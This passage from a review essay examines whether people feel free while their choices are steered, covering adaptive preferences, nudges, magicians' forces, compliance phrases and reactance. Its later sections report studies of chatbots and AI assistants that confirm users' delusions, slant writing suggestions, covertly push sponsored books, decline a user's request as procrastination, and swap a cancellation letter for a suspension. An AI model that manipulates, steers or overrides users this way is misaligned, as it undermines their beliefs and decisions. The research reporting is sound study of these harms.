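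Disability theorists raise a related complaint. Many disabled people report that their lives go well, and others explain this away as adaptation. But disabled people, unlike most of the doubters, know what their lives are like. Someone who stops missing an ability may have learned that they need it less than they thought, just as someone who moves to the country may learn that they can do without theatres. If observers disbelieve people whenever they are happier than expected, the observers' expectations become the standard. Gram and colleagues describe an experiment that shows how easily this happens. American students read about a devout Christian who tried to repress his homosexual impulses. Conservatives thought his religious principles reflected his true self, while liberals thought his impulses did.

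The charge of condescension doesn't always hold. Writing in a British prison, Jawaharlal Nehru said that Indians under colonial rule had acquired "the mentality of a good country-house servant", whose highest ambition was promotion within the house. Nussbaum quotes him to show that people can recognise adaptation in themselves, and that they can begin to demand independence as a result.

Every desire also depends partly on circumstances. Laws, parents and prices influence what people want, and a woman may love the harp because a harp teacher happened to live next door. If this dependence were enough to discredit a desire, it would discredit all of them. But culture's influence on people has limits. Nussbaum thinks that desires for food, health, security and the use of one's reason are fairly permanent, and that oppression can blunt them but not remove them. She had given property rights little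 weight in her list of the basic things that politics should secure, but she changed the list after hearing how much Indian women cared about owning land.

This leaves two ways to identify harmful adaptation, and the choice between them is awkward for the conjecture. Nussbaum and Khader ask whether a person has given up something that matters for any decent human life. This requires at least a rough list of those things, and Glisic turned to the feeling of freedom to avoid writing one. The alternative is to set aside what the person desires and test whether the desires are their own.

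### Tests of whether a desire is one's own

One test is whether people endorse a desire on reflection. Colburn requires only that they would judge its object to be valuable *if* they thought about it, so a devoted cancer researcher passes without ever having compared her work with other careers. But people's reflective judgments can adapt to their circumstances just as their desires can. The philosopher Marilyn Friedman imagines a wife who has grown up believing in obedience to her husband. She doesn't want to wash the dishes, and she wants to be rid of that reluctance. On reflection she will endorse obedience, though her reluctance seems closer to a wish of her own. Colburn adds that she may have come to value obedience because her society offers so little to independent women.

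Another test is to tell people how their desire arose and see whether they still accept it. This follows from Colburn's idea of covert influence. A friend might point out to Marta that she went off singing in the same month her manager refused her request. If she then admits that she misses it, her indifference was sour grapes. But she may quickly think of other reasons for staying at home, just as the cinema audience may think of reasons for wanting ice cream, and it is hard to tell whether these reasons are new. People who know why they gave up also pass the test. Jayamma, for example, knew that the wages were fixed and saw no point in minding.

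Bovens (1992) argues in *Sour grapes and character planning* that sour grapes leave a person with preferences that don't fit together, whereas character planning leaves a coherent set. The fox, for instance, still likes the kind of grapes he has rejected. Marta might say she finds choirs dull, yet stop at every open church door to listen. Such a mismatch could reveal a recent change in desires, but it may not reveal lifelong habituation, which can produce desires that fit together perfectly.

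The most practical way to test whether a desire has shrunk to fit the options is to restore the options and see whether the desire changes. Elster thinks adaptive preferences are easy to reverse, like a taste for city life that lasts only while one lives in the city, whereas changes that come from learning tend to last. Nussbaum finds that women who have learned to read, gained better health care or stood up to violence don't want to return to their earlier lives. She takes this as evidence that they learned something rather than merely getting used to new circumstances.

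Clinging to a new option is good evidence that someone wanted it all along, but it isn't conclusive, because people also become attached to whatever they have. In studies of the endowment effect, which Nussbaum cites through the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, people valued an object more once they owned it than when they could only buy it. Refusing a new option is also inconclusive. *When Microcredit Doesn't Empower Poor Women* discusses women who still prefer subordination to men after gaining access to small loans. They may truly value the traditional arrangement, or the loan may have changed too little, since independence isn't a useful option for a woman who loses her family's respect by acting on it. Some options can't be restored at all, and others may return too late for someone who has built a life without them.

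A person can want an option to exist without wanting to use it. Nussbaum describes Hamida Khala, a Muslim woman in Pakistan who had given up the veil, regretted it and in some respects wanted to return to it. When a political lobby asked her to support compulsory veiling for all women, she vehemently opposed it. Her refusal to impose the veil on others shows that she valued the choice, including the option of going unveiled, which she no longer wanted for herself. Without that refusal, her wish for the veil might have looked like adaptation.

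## Steering choices while people still feel free

Desires usually take months or years to shrink to fit a person's options. But a detail the person never notices, such as where a card lies on a table, can change their choice within seconds. Their options and wishes stay the same, so felt freedom is unlikely to fall.

### Following random dots

In *Feeling free*, Charles and Haggard tested whether people notice a very slight influence on a choice. Participants watched a cloud of moving dots. If the dots drifted up or down, participants had to press the matching arrow key. If the dots drifted both ways at once, participants could press either key. In easy trials, participants could see whether the dots drifted one way or both, while in hard trials the motion was too faint to tell. After each press, they rated their freedom on a scale from "It was obvious which response to make" to "I had to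 make up my own mind".

In the free trials, upward and downward motion balanced out on average, but random fluctuations made one direction slightly stronger from moment to moment. Charles and Haggard calculated how far these fluctuations favoured the key the person pressed. The average would have been zero if people had ignored the fluctuations, but it was above zero, so people tended to press the key that the dots happened to favour. The effect was large in the easy trials (1.49 standard deviations) and smaller and much less certain in the hard ones (0.51). People who knew they could choose freely may have used the dots like a coin toss because they had no other basis for choosing.

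In the easy trials, people felt less free overall when the dots had favoured their choice more. This pattern seems to have come from the choices that went against the dots, which people rated as freer. When Charles and Haggard looked only at choices that went along with the dots, a stronger influence didn't go with a lower rating. In the hard trials, the ratings had no detectable connection with the influence.

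The analysis included only 14 of the 20 people recruited, though each of them did about 1,500 trials. The scale's wording, "I had to make up my own mind", is closer to the judgement of self-determination that people made about difficult donations than to feeling free. Slower choices got higher ratings in this study, whereas Lau and colleagues found that easy decisions feel freer.

Another experiment with moving dots, *Detaching from influence in decision-making*, distinguished resisting an influence from being independent of it. A coloured cue signalled whether participants should respond in line with the dots, respond against them, or detach themselves from the dots and choose freely. People felt freer and more detached when they responded against the dots, even when they had been instructed to.

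But someone who always does the opposite of a suggestion depends on it completely. Suppose that a suggestion is equally likely to be "left" or "right", and that a person follows it with probability $p$. The mutual information between suggestion and choice, which measures how much one reveals about the other, is then

$$I = 1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

This is zero bits when $p$ is 0.5, and one bit, the maximum, when $p$ is 0 or 1. A person who follows 90% of suggestions and a person who follows 10% are equally predictable, at 0.53 bits each. If opposing a suggestion feels like independence, the second person will feel much freer. Anyone who knows about the habit can steer that person toward one option by recommending the other.

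### Forced cards and swapped choices

Magicians use "forces" to make spectators pick a particular card while believing they chose freely. For *Subtly encouraging more deliberate decisions*, Alice Pailhès and Gustav Kuhn put four cards face down in a row and asked people to push one forward. The third card from the left is the easiest to reach with the right hand. Across two experiments with 100 people each, 52% chose it, about twice the 25% expected by chance. These people felt as free as those who chose another card. In the first experiment, they guessed 40% of people would pick the same card, but 55% did.

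A small change in the instructions weakened the force. In the second experiment, 60% of people took the third card when the experimenter asked them to "push" a card, but only 36% did when she asked them to "choose" one and then push it. People asked to "choose" also felt freer, although the first experiment had found no such difference. So felt freedom can rise as an influence gets weaker. However, how free people felt didn't show which of them had taken the forced card.

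A question about deliberation was slightly more informative. The more deliberate people said their choice had been, the less likely they were to have taken the third card (p = 0.045). Those who avoided it typically recalled thinking of it first and then changing their minds. Ratings of deliberation barely correlated with ratings of freedom (0.14), so asking people how they decided might reveal more about hidden influence than asking how free they felt.

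Nobody had a reason to prefer one face-down card to another, so the force didn't keep anyone from a card they wanted. The result shows that people can miss an influence on a trivial choice. They might look harder for one if they were choosing a pension.

Pailhès and Kuhn relate their findings to research on choice blindness by Lars Hall, Petter Johansson and others. In these experiments, which have used jam, tea and political opinions, researchers let people choose, secretly swap what they chose for something else, and then ask them to explain their choice. Many people don't notice the swap and give reasons for preferring what they had turned down. Unlike the card force, which changes what people pick, the swap happens after they have chosen. Someone who doesn't notice it has lost control over the outcome but has no reason to feel less free.

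### "But you are free to refuse"

Telling people they are free to refuse a request can also make them more willing to agree. In *Evocation of Freedom and Compliance*, Guéguen and Pascual (2000) had young people ask 80 strangers in a French shopping centre for bus money. Half were also told, "But you are free to accept or to refuse." Of these, 47.5% agreed, compared with 10% of the others. Among those who agreed, the people told they were free to refuse also offered more, 7.05 francs on average compared with 3.25.

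Guéguen and Pascual didn't ask participants how free they felt. They suggested that the phrase might make people feel free and therefore more committed to helping. But they said it could instead appeal to a sense of social responsibility, lead people to see the reasons for giving as their own, or make them feel guilty about refusing. Self-determination theory treats guilt as a form of inner pressure, so it would be a poor sign of freedom.

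Christopher Carpenter's 2013 meta-analysis of 42 studies found a much smaller average effect. *Operationalizations of the “but you are free” technique with the word liberty* (2015) reports it as φ = 0.13, where φ is a correlation between two yes-or-no variables. The shopping centre figures give a φ of 0.41. According to VICE's *get what you want from people by making them think they have a choice*, the phrase doubles the chance of a yes. With a φ of 0.13, that is nearly true if few people would have agreed anyway, because agreement would rise from 10% to 19%. If 40% would have agreed anyway, it would rise to only 53%.

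Even this average may be too high. In *The Effectiveness of the "But-you-are-free" technique*, Fillon, Souchet, Pascual and colleagues (2023) combined 52 experiments with 19,528 people and found a medium effect of 0.44 standard deviations. But they judged only seven studies to have a low risk of bias, and in those the effect was 0.11, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.18 to 0.40. They also estimated that if researchers reported every study they ran, only 6% of studies like these would give a significant result, compared with 5% if the technique had no effect.

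Guéguen's record is another reason for caution. Retraction Watch's *Five studies from “Bust Size and Hitchhiking” author retracted* (2025) reports that a journal retracted five of his papers over implausible methods and data, among other problems. The 2000 paper isn't one of them, and his university cleared him of wrongdoing in 2019. But Nick Brown, who has examined Guéguen's work for years, thinks the problems affect dozens of Guéguen's papers.

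Some later experiments have found the effect again. *Free to Say No* (2017) reports that people were more willing to fill in a survey or lend a stranger their phone when the request included "feel free to say no". In *Does “chaining” always work towards compliance gaining?*, Pascual, Salanova and colleagues first studied 628 passers-by in China and France. The phrase increased donations for cancer prevention (φ = 0.19), but it no longer helped when the collector also mentioned that many people had already given. In a second study, people gave much the same reasons for donating or refusing whether or not they had heard the phrase. They didn't mention feeling free, though the phrase may still have worked that way.

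Carpenter and Pascual (2016) came closer to measuring the feeling. In an online survey of 131 Americans, people saw a request as less of a threat to their freedom when it included the phrase. In a separate field study in France, Norway and the United States, the phrase increased compliance. The two results are consistent, but they come from different people, so we can't tell whether those who felt less threatened were the ones who agreed.

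### Giving people the words to refuse

Schlund, Sommers and Bohns (2024), in *Giving people the words to say no leads them to feel freer to say yes*, measured felt freedom and compliance in the same people. An experimenter asked students to unlock their phones and hand them over so that she could take them out of the room and "check for some things". Most people say they would rather not agree to this. In earlier studies, telling people they could refuse without penalty hadn't made them feel freer to do so. Vernhout and colleagues' promise of later freedom was similarly ineffective.

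Schlund and colleagues suspected that people knew they *could* refuse but not how to do it politely. They told one group "If you'd like to refuse, you may do so", and a second group "If you'd like to refuse, please say the words, 'I'd rather not.'" The second group felt freer to say no, averaging 4.71 on a scale from 1 to 7, compared with 4.25 for the first. A larger study with slightly longer scripts found a smaller difference, 4.83 compared with 4.51.

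Most people handed over their phones anyway. In the first study, 70% of those given the words complied, compared with 80% of the others. In the second, the figures were 78% and 83%. Neither difference was statistically significant, and the combined difference narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

The words may have made it easier to refuse. If so, people were right to feel freer, and a few more of them may have kept their phones. Or the words may have mainly changed how people felt about complying. Schlund and colleagues note that charities would probably welcome a method that makes donors feel free to refuse without significantly reducing donations. Such a method would be an improvement for donors who are glad to give, but those who would rather keep their money would still lose it while feeling better about the request.

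### Default nudges and disclosure

A nudge changes how options are presented so that people are more likely to choose one of them, without forbidding the others. A default nudge selects an option in advance, for example by ticking a box on a form.

In the three studies of *And How Would That Make You Feel?*, participants read about hypothetical nudges. They expected a default to put them under more pressure than open persuasion would, and to leave them with less autonomy and less satisfaction with their choice. They didn't expect this of a social norm nudge, which tells people what most others do.

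Describing a default draws attention to it, while people filling in a real form might overlook it. Wachner, Adriaanse and De Ridder (2021), in *The effect of nudges on autonomy in hypothetical and real life settings*, therefore distinguished expected from experienced autonomy. Some people only imagined being asked to fill in a longer questionnaire and predicted how autonomous they would feel. Others were really asked, and rated their autonomy after answering. In some cases, "yes" was already selected.

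Only ratings from real choices can show whether a default lowers felt autonomy. Even if it doesn't, the default may not be good for people. They may still feel free because they didn't notice it, took it as helpful advice, or wanted that option anyway. Someone who spends another twenty minutes on a dull questionnaire because they overlooked a pre-ticked box can feel entirely autonomous.

Telling people about the default should rule out the first explanation, provided they read the notice. According to *Nudgeability*, a review of what makes people susceptible to nudges, defaults usually still work when disclosed. In one series of experiments, students imagined choosing courses, some of which were already selected. The default worked better when they knew that the university administration had set it, perhaps because they took it as a recommendation from people who know the courses. In *Transparent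 by choice*, Paunov, Vogel and colleagues (2022) also found that disclosing a default in advance increased compliance with it.

This counts against the idea that defaults work only by deception. But it also means disclosure may not protect people from a bad default. If they trust whoever set it more than they should, an honest notice can make them more likely to accept it. These findings concern what people chose, so they don't show how free people felt once they knew about the default.

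### Reactance

Reactance, or resistance to losing a freedom, works against attempts to steer people. *Don't Tread on Me* (Rosenberg, Coulson and colleagues, 2026) reviews the theory, which the psychologist Jack Brehm proposed in 1966. People experience reactance only if they know they have the freedom and feel able to use it, so Marta wouldn't react to losing the contract clause she had never read.

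Bans, threats of bans, words such as "must" and obvious attempts to persuade all trigger reactance. Even a favour can trigger it if people feel pressed to return it. In *You Must Stay at Home!*, Krpan and Dolan found that people felt threatened and angry when messages during the COVID-19 pandemic commanded them to do something. Some people also do the forbidden thing out of defiance. When American states raised the drinking age from 18 to 21, college students under 21 drank more.

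Reactance tends to be weak in some situations where people have most to lose. People may give up after trying and failing to win back a freedom, and they are less motivated to try if success seems impossible. This fits Laurin and colleagues' finding that people rationalise restrictions that look final. Feeling insecure can also weaken reactance. In one experiment by Rosenberg and Siegel, a controlling message provoked more reactance than a supportive one only among people who felt safe and certain.

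Persuaders can also avoid reactance. Rosenberg and colleagues describe a television drama about teenage pregnancy that seemed less like persuasion than a news programme did, and led to stronger intentions among women to have safe sex. A persuader can offer two ways of complying instead of one, or add "The choice is yours" at the end, though this can backfire if the message was already mild. A persuader can also send an irritating message first as a decoy, so that people direct their resistance at it and have less left for the message that matters. The chapter shows how such techniques could encourage parents to vaccinate their children, but most of the techniques would work just as well for a message that goes against people's interests.

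Subtle pressure can still provoke reactance. In early studies, people showed it after merely making a decision or publicly committing to a position, without any open threat to their freedom. But reactance doesn't always stop persuasion. *Message effects on psychological reactance meta analyses* (2025) reports that anger correlates with persuasion at −0.23 and negative thoughts at −0.18, so each accounts for only about 3 to 5% of the variation in how much messages persuade people. Reactance is therefore a modest defence against open pressure, and probably a weaker one against steering that people don't notice.

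### Does a helpful nudge take anything away?

Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularised nudging, argue that a good nudge leaves people free. Every option remains, declining is easy, and the nudge leads people towards something they themselves want, such as saving enough for old age. Often there is also no neutral alternative, since some card has to lie third from the left and the boxes on a form have to start either ticked or empty.

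Suppose Marta's hospital introduces a new form for shift requests. Her manager knows about her choir, so her form arrives with "Thursdays off" already ticked. She leaves it ticked, gets Thursdays off and sings with her choir. She could have removed the tick, and the hospital would have respected that, so she has lost neither options nor control.

Now suppose the manager is short of staff and ticks "available on Thursdays" instead. Marta overlooks it and misses her rehearsals. She had the same options and the same control, and she may have felt just as free when she handed in the form. The only difference is how well the default fits her values. The defence of nudging therefore depends on what the designer knows and wants, which we can't infer from Marta's feeling of freedom.

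Critics also object to the helpful version, because the manager did some of Marta's choosing for her. This matters if, as Raibley and Tiberius hold, well-being means realising values *through one's own agency*. Defenders can reply that nobody has time to think about every box, and that a good default leaves Marta more time for decisions she cares about. She might also still want the tick after learning why it was there, in which case it wouldn't be covert influence in Colburn's sense. But if she keeps it, she may just be trusting her manager, who isn't the best source of advice because the manager needs people on Thursdays.

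A more demanding test gives two similar groups opposite defaults. Suppose 80% end up with Thursdays off when the form suggests it, and only 20% when it suggests the reverse. If nobody chooses something just to defy the form, 60% take whatever it suggests. Some of them may not mind either way. For each of the others, one of the two defaults must be the wrong one, even if both groups report feeling equally free. Finding out which would require asking them to choose without a default, once they know how each choice would affect their evenings.

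## What happens to felt and actual freedom when people use AI systems

A pre-ticked box on a form steers everyone in the same direction, but a chatbot can adapt to each person, and people often ask it for the advice that steers them. Several recent studies measure what people then do, and some also measure whether they noticed the steering, but very few measure how free they felt.

### Disempowerment in conversations with Claude

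*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed 1.5 million conversations with the chatbot Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Two of its four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that the person has false beliefs about reality, makes value judgements that don't reflect their own values, or acts against those values. Suppose Marta, the nurse, quarrels with a friend from her choir and asks a chatbot about it. If the answer wrongly convinces her that the friend envies her, she has a false belief. If she has always valued loyalty but accepts the chatbot's view that loyalty to difficult people is a weakness, her judgement doesn't reflect her own values. If she wanted to make up but sends the cold message the chatbot drafted, she acts against her values.

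This definition leaves out what options a person has. A prisoner who understands his situation and acts on his values counts as empowered, however little he can do. The definition also leaves out a large part of value fulfilment. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who values deep friendships and works at them, but whose friends live too far away. That person is empowered under this definition but doesn't have the friendships.

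A transcript rarely shows what a person values, so the researchers mostly measured *potential* for disempowerment. A conversation has severe potential if, for example, the chatbot confirms a user's delusion about a government plot, or the user hands over moral judgements or decisions entirely. Language models rated each conversation on four levels, from none to severe. In a comparison with human raters, more than 95% of the models' ratings were within one level of the human rating, which is a lenient test on a scale with only four levels.

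Severe potential was rare. It appeared for distorted beliefs in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300, and less often for value judgements and actions, though both of those rates were above one in 10,000. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

Some conversations showed signs that the harm had already happened. In 0.048% of conversations, users had adopted a false belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In 0.018%, users had acted against their values, typically by sending a message the chatbot had written. There were no such signs for value judgements in this sample. All these figures are probably too low, because someone who regrets following a chatbot's advice has little reason to go back and tell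 it.

### What a thumbs-up can show

Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations with Claude, from late 2024 to late 2025, that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower the user got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, whether the risk was to the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions.

When harm had visibly happened, users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average approval, but approval was far below average among users who had acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own.

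Part of this split comes from the method. The researchers recognise a distorted action largely by the user's regret, in remarks such as "it wasn't me" and "I should have listened to my own intuition". People who have just written that are unlikely to click thumbs-up. The researchers recognise a distorted belief by different signs, such as the user thanking the chatbot for opening their eyes and then acting on what it told them. So the ratings suggest that approval falls once people realise something has gone wrong, and most of those with false beliefs hadn't realised it. The ratings don't show that people mind bad actions more than false beliefs.

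Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings don't measure whether users feel free. A man who can't bring himself to answer his ex-wife may be delighted with the message a chatbot writes for him and still feel he had no choice but to ask for it. Another user may give advice a thumbs-down because it was wrong, yet feel entirely free to ignore it. Each rating also covers a whole conversation, comes only from people who bothered to rate, and doesn't show how the same person would have rated a different answer.

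People who notice that someone is pressuring them tend to resent it, so if users had felt pushed in the conversations with high potential, they should have given more thumbs-down ratings. Their approval is therefore weak evidence that they didn't feel pushed, but it can't show that they felt freer than usual.

The regretful remarks are closer to reports of felt freedom than the ratings are. "It wasn't me" is almost exactly what you would expect from someone who lacks autonomy in the sense of self-determination theory. But the remark came after the message was sent. Users who adopted the chatbot's scripts often accepted them with words like "perfect", and if asked at that moment, they would probably have said they felt free.

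### An agent that asks only at risky moments

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomy Reshapes How Personalization Affects Privacy Concerns and Trust in LLM Agents*, asked people how much control they felt they had. Their 450 participants used an AI agent that wrote messages for them in a group chat with programs playing either work colleagues or relatives planning a trip. Beforehand, participants supplied real information about themselves, including things they didn't want the others in the chat to know.

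One version of the agent needed the participant's approval for every message. Another sent messages by itself, but held back any that seemed to contain sensitive information until the participant approved or edited them. The third was fully automatic, and participants could only watch. The researchers also varied whether the agent had access to all of the participant's information, only the harmless part, or none. This made nine groups of 50 people.

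People whose agent had full access felt more in control when it asked for approval only at risky moments than when it always asked, even though they had fewer decisions to make. The difference in perceived control was 0.48 points on a scale from 1 to 5 (95% confidence interval 0.09 to 0.84). Zhang and colleagues suggest that approving every message tires people and burdens them with responsibility, while a well-timed interruption helps them do what they care about.

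They also report that people using this version were better at spotting leaks. For each person in the three groups below, the agent put at least one of that person's secrets into a message.

| When the agent asked for approval | Noticed sensitive information | Removed some of it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| For every message | 31 of 50 | 30 of 50 |
| Only for messages that seemed risky | 34 of 50 | 28 of 50 |
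| Never | 29 of 50 | Not possible |

A difference of three people in 50 could easily be chance, and the statistical analysis showed no reliable effect on noticing. The people who noticed more leaks also didn't remove more of them. The experiment shows that felt control doesn't simply grow with the number of approvals. The conjecture would have much stronger support if felt control had followed *effective* oversight instead, but there is little evidence that it did.

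The agent that asked only at risky moments also had a weakness that its users couldn't see. It relied on a detector, which missed 61 of the 377 leaking messages in the whole experiment. Participants whose agent always asked could still catch a leak that the detector had missed, but the risk-only agent sent the message without asking. This happened with 24 messages, affecting 21 of the 50 people in that group. The researchers had also replaced participants in the risk-only group who never got a correct warning, which probably made this version look more reliable than it would in ordinary use.

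When the agent had no secrets to leak, always asking did best, and 86% of those participants rated their control above the middle of the scale. Of the people who could only watch while the agent gave away their secrets, 42% also rated their control above the middle.

### Writing with a biased assistant

Many email programs and word processors now suggest how to continue a sentence. In an experiment reported in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), people wrote about whether social media is good for society while an assistant suggested text that favoured one side. Their views shifted towards that side. Most were unaware of this slant and believed that the assistant hadn't affected their argument.

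A larger study, *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues* (Science Advances, March 2026), got the same result. In two preregistered experiments, 2,582 people wrote about contested issues such as the death penalty. Their attitudes moved towards the assistant's position, and most of them were unaware of its bias and its influence. According to The Transmitter, most people described the suggestions as "reasonable and balanced". The same kind of material had less effect when presented as plain text, so reading the arguments can't fully explain the shift. Warning people about the bias, before or after they wrote, didn't reduce the effect.

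Changing one's mind after reading a good point isn't a loss of freedom. But the 2023 experiment assigned the assistant's side at random, so some people moved one way and others the opposite way only because of the group they were in. As with opposite defaults on a form, the two groups can't both have ended up with the view that suited them best.

For *Reactive Writers* (2026), Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues had 19 people write about social media with an opinionated AI assistant, then interviewed them straight afterwards while playing back a recording of the session. The assistant offered a suggestion whenever the writer paused for a second or two. Several writers said they stopped thinking about what to write next and started judging whether they agreed with the suggestion. They often kept suggestions that they agreed with or that merely didn't contradict their views.

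Participants still felt in control, because they could always delete or change the text. One said, "I didn't have any pressure, I have my free will, I hope." The same person saw in the recording that the text had drifted from a neutral starting point, and was fine with that. Another had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because they "weren't wrong". But a third noticed how positive the suggestions were and decided not to use them.

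Bhat and colleagues also analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. The more suggestions people saw on a topic, the more they wrote about it, including in their own words. Some of this correlation would appear even if the suggestions had no influence, because the assistant continued what people had already begun to write.

The interviews are the most direct evidence here that people can feel free while software steers them. They don't show that the assistant made anyone feel *freer*, since the researchers didn't interview a comparison group that wrote without it. The writers' feeling was also partly accurate, because they could delete every word. But they lacked a sense of which ideas they would have had on their own, and being able to delete words didn't give them one.

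Some writers may accept the influence knowingly. In *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), 669 people wrote paragraphs about their political opinions and could then edit a version written by AI. Some first had to acknowledge a warning, for example that AI tends to make people's opinions seem more extreme. Without a warning, 23.1% edited the AI's paragraph and 57.8% preferred it to their own, and no warning reliably changed either figure. People may have clicked the warning away, or they may have thought that clearer prose was worth some distortion. In the second case, they made their own choice, even if an observer might not like it.

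### Choosing a book with a chatbot's help

The most thorough experiment on steering is *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026). In it, 2,012 regular e-book readers each picked a book from a catalogue of 5,495, expecting to receive it. Some used an ordinary search page, and the rest talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models of the time. A random fifth of the books that came up were "sponsored".

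| Version | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Search page, sponsored books at the top | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, sponsored books first but described neutrally | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| The same, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot with instructions to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

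People who saw no bias count as zero in the accuracy figures. The labels raised accuracy but didn't significantly reduce the number of people who chose a sponsored book.

We can't identify from these figures who was both steered and unaware, but we can calculate a minimum number. Persuasion raised the share choosing a sponsored book by 34.4 percentage points over the neutral chatbot, so it must have changed the choice of at least 34.4% of participants in that version. Only 22.3% reported any bias. Even if persuasion changed the choice of everyone who reported bias, it also changed the choice of at least 12% of participants who didn't notice any. The same calculation gives no minimum for the chatbot that hid its intent, because it raised the share by about 14 points and 14.6% reported bias. Many of the people it swayed were very probably unaware too, but the totals don't prove it.

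The models steered readers toward the sponsored books more by describing the others briefly and with reservations than by praising the sponsored ones. Every book stayed in the catalogue, so readers could still choose any of them, but the models gave them fewer reasons to choose the unsponsored ones.

The experiment gave no clear evidence that persuasion left readers with worse books. When Salvi and colleagues let everyone swap their book for one dollar, between 30.3% and 38.7% kept it, with no significant differences between the versions. The researchers conclude that persuasion created real conviction. Another possible reason for the similar rates is that little was at stake. The chatbot's search tool returned the five books closest to the reader's request, and the sponsored one was among them, so it was usually a fairly good match. With about 400 people in each version, the experiment could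 also have missed a difference of a few percentage points.

Next, the researchers told everyone which books had been sponsored and repeated the offer. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion versions, including the one with labels, and by a non-significant 1.2 points with the search page. Most people who had kept their book kept it again, as we would expect if it suited them or they had become attached to it.

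People who used a chatbot were more satisfied with the experience than people who used the search page, but they weren't more confident that the book was a good fit or more likely to expect to read it within a month. This is a small example of a pleasant feeling increasing without any sign that people got more of what they wanted. However, the feeling was satisfaction rather than felt freedom, and it was higher even with the neutral chatbot, so steering didn't cause it.

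### Noticing influence and resisting it

In these studies influence mostly went unnoticed, but *Annie, Are You Okay?* (2026) suggests that people who notice it do not always resist. Participants ranked a set of items and then saw an AI system's ranking. Those who received advice tailored to their situation moved further towards the system's ranking than other participants did, even though they also reported feeling more influenced. They rated the system as no more or less trustworthy, competent or likeable, so a satisfaction survey would have missed both the influence and their awareness of it.

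The evidence on warnings is mixed. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested a chatbot that took the user's side in personal conflicts. Labels changed what people thought of the chatbot but not how far it swayed them. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* describes three experiments in which people classified fictitious tissue samples with help from a biased system. A warning that the system could make mistakes reduced the bias that people picked up from it.

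*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* also tested a warning. In the experiment, 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which had instructions to argue truthfully for the view most economists hold. ChatGPT persuaded people less if they had first read that its training data leaned towards the party they opposed.

The warnings that worked may have done so because people could keep the advice separate from their own thinking, either checking it against a tissue sample or dismissing it as the other side's opinion. That is harder with a sentence that is already part of their own essay. But resisting advice isn't always good. In the economics experiment, participants started out disagreeing with most economists, and the warning helped them keep disagreeing. They may have felt more independent, but they were probably less well informed.

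### When the assistant changes what people do

An AI system that acts for someone can change the outcome after the person has decided. *When History Overrides Intent* (Yang, 2026) collects 118 public reports of AI systems misreading or overriding what users wanted, sometimes because of earlier conversations. One user asked for another image prompt as a last try. The assistant listed the day's earlier "final" attempts, called this procrastination and declined to help.

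Yang then ran an experiment in which 360 people were told to cancel something. Some participants got an assistant that openly resisted. Fewer of them finished the task, but the letters they did send followed the instruction. Others got an assistant that wrote a letter asking for a suspension instead of a cancellation, and 75.0% of them sent it. Eleven of these people said at the end that they still wanted to cancel.

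Those eleven are the clearest cases of harm, because the letter they sent contradicted their stated wish. The others who sent it may have come to think that a suspension was better, or may have adjusted their wish to fit the letter in front of them. People sent the substituted letter without difficulty, whereas open resistance, which is irritating and probably makes people feel less free, left their decisions intact.

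People can also find out later that a system had aims of its own. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults chat for a month with a companion called Day, without telling them that it had a goal for each conversation. When the researchers revealed the goals, some participants felt empowered and others felt disenchanted. Because the conversations were already over, the revelation could change only how people saw them. With so few participants and no comparison group, the study can't show which reaction is more common.

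### Do chatbots give an illusion of agency?

*What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (Ghosh, Narayanan Venkit et al., 2026) argues that felt and actual freedom diverge when people use chatbots. A chatbot accepts almost any request, so its users seem to be in charge. But it usually gives a single answer where a search engine would list several sources, and users can't see what the answer leaves out or how it was produced. Many answers end with a choice of next steps, which lets users decide where the conversation goes but doesn't prompt them to dispute what they have just read.

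The paper cites good evidence that the answers are narrow. In one study, models of different sizes and families all gave one of two answers when asked for a metaphor for time. The paper also cites research on invented facts and on references that don't support the claims attached to them. But this evidence is about the answers. Ghosh and colleagues don't measure how much agency people feel they have, so the word "illusion" is their interpretation. Bhat and colleagues' interviews with writers give that interpretation some support, though the writers used an autocomplete tool, not a chatbot.

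The interpretation also depends on what agency means. Ghosh and colleagues include in it the ability to make informed judgments about results and to shape how AI is developed and deployed. By that standard, people have little agency over a search engine either. If agency means having options, chatbot users have plenty, because they can ask for ten metaphors or for the best case against the answer they just got. But many won't think to ask, and an option they don't think of does them little good, like the clause in Marta's contract that she never read.

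Salvi and colleagues' results suggest that instructing the chatbot to persuade affected people's choices much more than conversation itself did. When the chatbot had no such instructions, people chose sponsored books only slightly more often than with the search page, and the difference wasn't significant. Steering people towards sponsored books is only one kind of influence, though, and a neutral chatbot might still narrow what people read without favouring any sponsor.

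### Which parts of the pattern the studies show

None of these studies shows felt freedom rising while both options and value fulfilment fall. They show parts of that pattern, in different people and with different measures.

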